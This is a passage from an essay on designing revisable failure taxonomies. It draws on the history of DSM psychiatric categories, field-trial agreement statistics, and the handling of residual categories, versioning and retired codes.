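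Hyman objects to the sharp boundaries between the major disorders, though he does not think the disorders are inventions. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder run in families, and people in different countries and periods have described similar symptoms. But genetic studies find that the two disorders share some risk factors, and one family may include people with either diagnosis or something in between.

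In Hyman's account, most of the harm came from requiring everyone to use the categories. Funders could have asked researchers to report DSM diagnoses for comparison while also paying for studies that ignored the boundaries between them. Hyman recommends a similar approach of leaving most existing criteria alone for now, regrouping the disorders and testing new measures alongside them.

### Agreement on a diagnosis that may not be real

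The field trials for the fifth edition measured how often clinicians agreed. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports results from 11 academic centres, where two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions. Neither knew of any previous diagnosis. The trials produced sufficiently precise kappas for 23 diagnoses, of which 14 reached at least 0.40. The following are for adults:

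| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia | 0.78 |
| PTSD | 0.67 |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 0.50 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis | About 0 |

Schizoaffective disorder combines symptoms of schizophrenia with those of a mood disorder. Hyman questions the category and thinks psychiatry might eventually retire it, yet clinicians agreed on it much more than on major depression. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the trials, says that revisions to the DSM had largely resolved the difficulty of telling schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder apart. Psychiatrists had therefore learned to agree on boundaries that the genetic evidence only partly supports. Tsou (2016), in *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and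 the history of the DSM*, similarly credits DSM-III with reliable categories but argues that the manual has persistently failed to provide valid ones.

High agreement can also come from overlap between diagnoses. The field trial paper describes a hypothetical patient who meets the criteria for PTSD and three other disorders. One clinician records all four, while the other attributes every symptom to PTSD. Across many such patients, agreement on PTSD would be high and agreement on the other three much lower, even though the clinicians had seen the same symptoms.

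Low agreement is ambiguous too. The kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at one centre and 0.27 at another, although both used the same criteria, so the patients or the clinicians must have differed in some way that affected agreement. Kappas for agent failures are not directly comparable with any of these figures, because coders usually read the same trace, whereas a patient may tell two interviewers different things.

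Even the meaning of "good" agreement changed. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter whose authors include two people who conducted the DSM-III trial, reports that they counted only kappas above 0.7 as good and got 0.66 overall. The DSM-5 trials counted kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 as good. A reader who saw only the word "good" would miss the lower standard, although the results are hard to compare because DSM-III combined many rare diagnoses into larger groups.

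### Designing categories that people can revise

The medical sources suggest several safeguards, but none compares a scheme that has a safeguard with a similar one that lacks it, so the evidence for them is indirect.

Keeping free-text descriptions alongside the codes has the best support. Palojoki and colleagues could create new classes because the hospital's reports consisted mainly of such descriptions. From tick-box answers, they could have learned only how often staff used the old categories. They still had to set aside 74 reports that lacked enough detail, so a form should prompt for the facts that later coders are likely to need.

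The residual category, which holds whatever the other categories do not cover, is also worth reviewing. Star and Bowker define it as what a classification cannot formally represent. According to Hyman, "not otherwise specified" diagnoses may approach a majority among autism spectrum, eating and personality disorders. A residual that large strongly suggests that the named categories fit badly. The Finnish team found several of its new classes by looking at incidents that did not fit.

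Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, observes that things end up in residual categories for many different reasons. A form should record the reason, because a report with too little detail calls for better reporting, while a clear description that fits no category may call for a new one. The ICD spreads its residual codes throughout the classification instead of using one large "other", so a reviewer can see which part of the scheme has the problem.

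The evidence for classifying failures along several axes is mixed. Separate fields for the user's action, the software and the workflow would let a coder describe Jabin's duplicate order without choosing among them. Skrisovska and colleagues recommend combining a general taxonomy of error with one designed for clinical teaching, partly because they found six correlations between the two in surveys of 124 course participants and 13 tutors. But each group had 50 possible pairs of categories, and about one pair in ten would pass their threshold by chance, so chance alone could have produced about ten correlations across the two groups.

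Axes can also become fixed too early. DSM-III put personality disorders on a separate axis, and Hyman says later research found no convincing scientific justification for doing so. A new axis therefore needs the same testing as a new category.

Versioning means giving each edition of a scheme a number and recording which one a coder used. The main argument for it is that changes in definition can cause confusion. MAST's categories and percentages changed between versions of the paper, and the American schizophrenia rate fell when DSM-III narrowed the definition. Readers can spot such a change from a version number, but to measure its effect, coders would have to apply both versions to the same sample. Hyman welcomes plans to treat the DSM and ICD as "living documents", because researchers could then add new measures without waiting a decade for the next edition.

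Rules for retiring terms rest mostly on argument and a few historical examples. When doctors stopped using "hysteria", they divided its patients among many other diagnoses, and Bowker and Star say that such breaks leave no continuous trace back to the old system. A retired code should therefore stay in the codebook, with the date and reason for its retirement and the codes that replaced it. If several codes replaced it, someone has to reread the original reports to reclassify its cases, which is possible only if the organisation has kept those reports.
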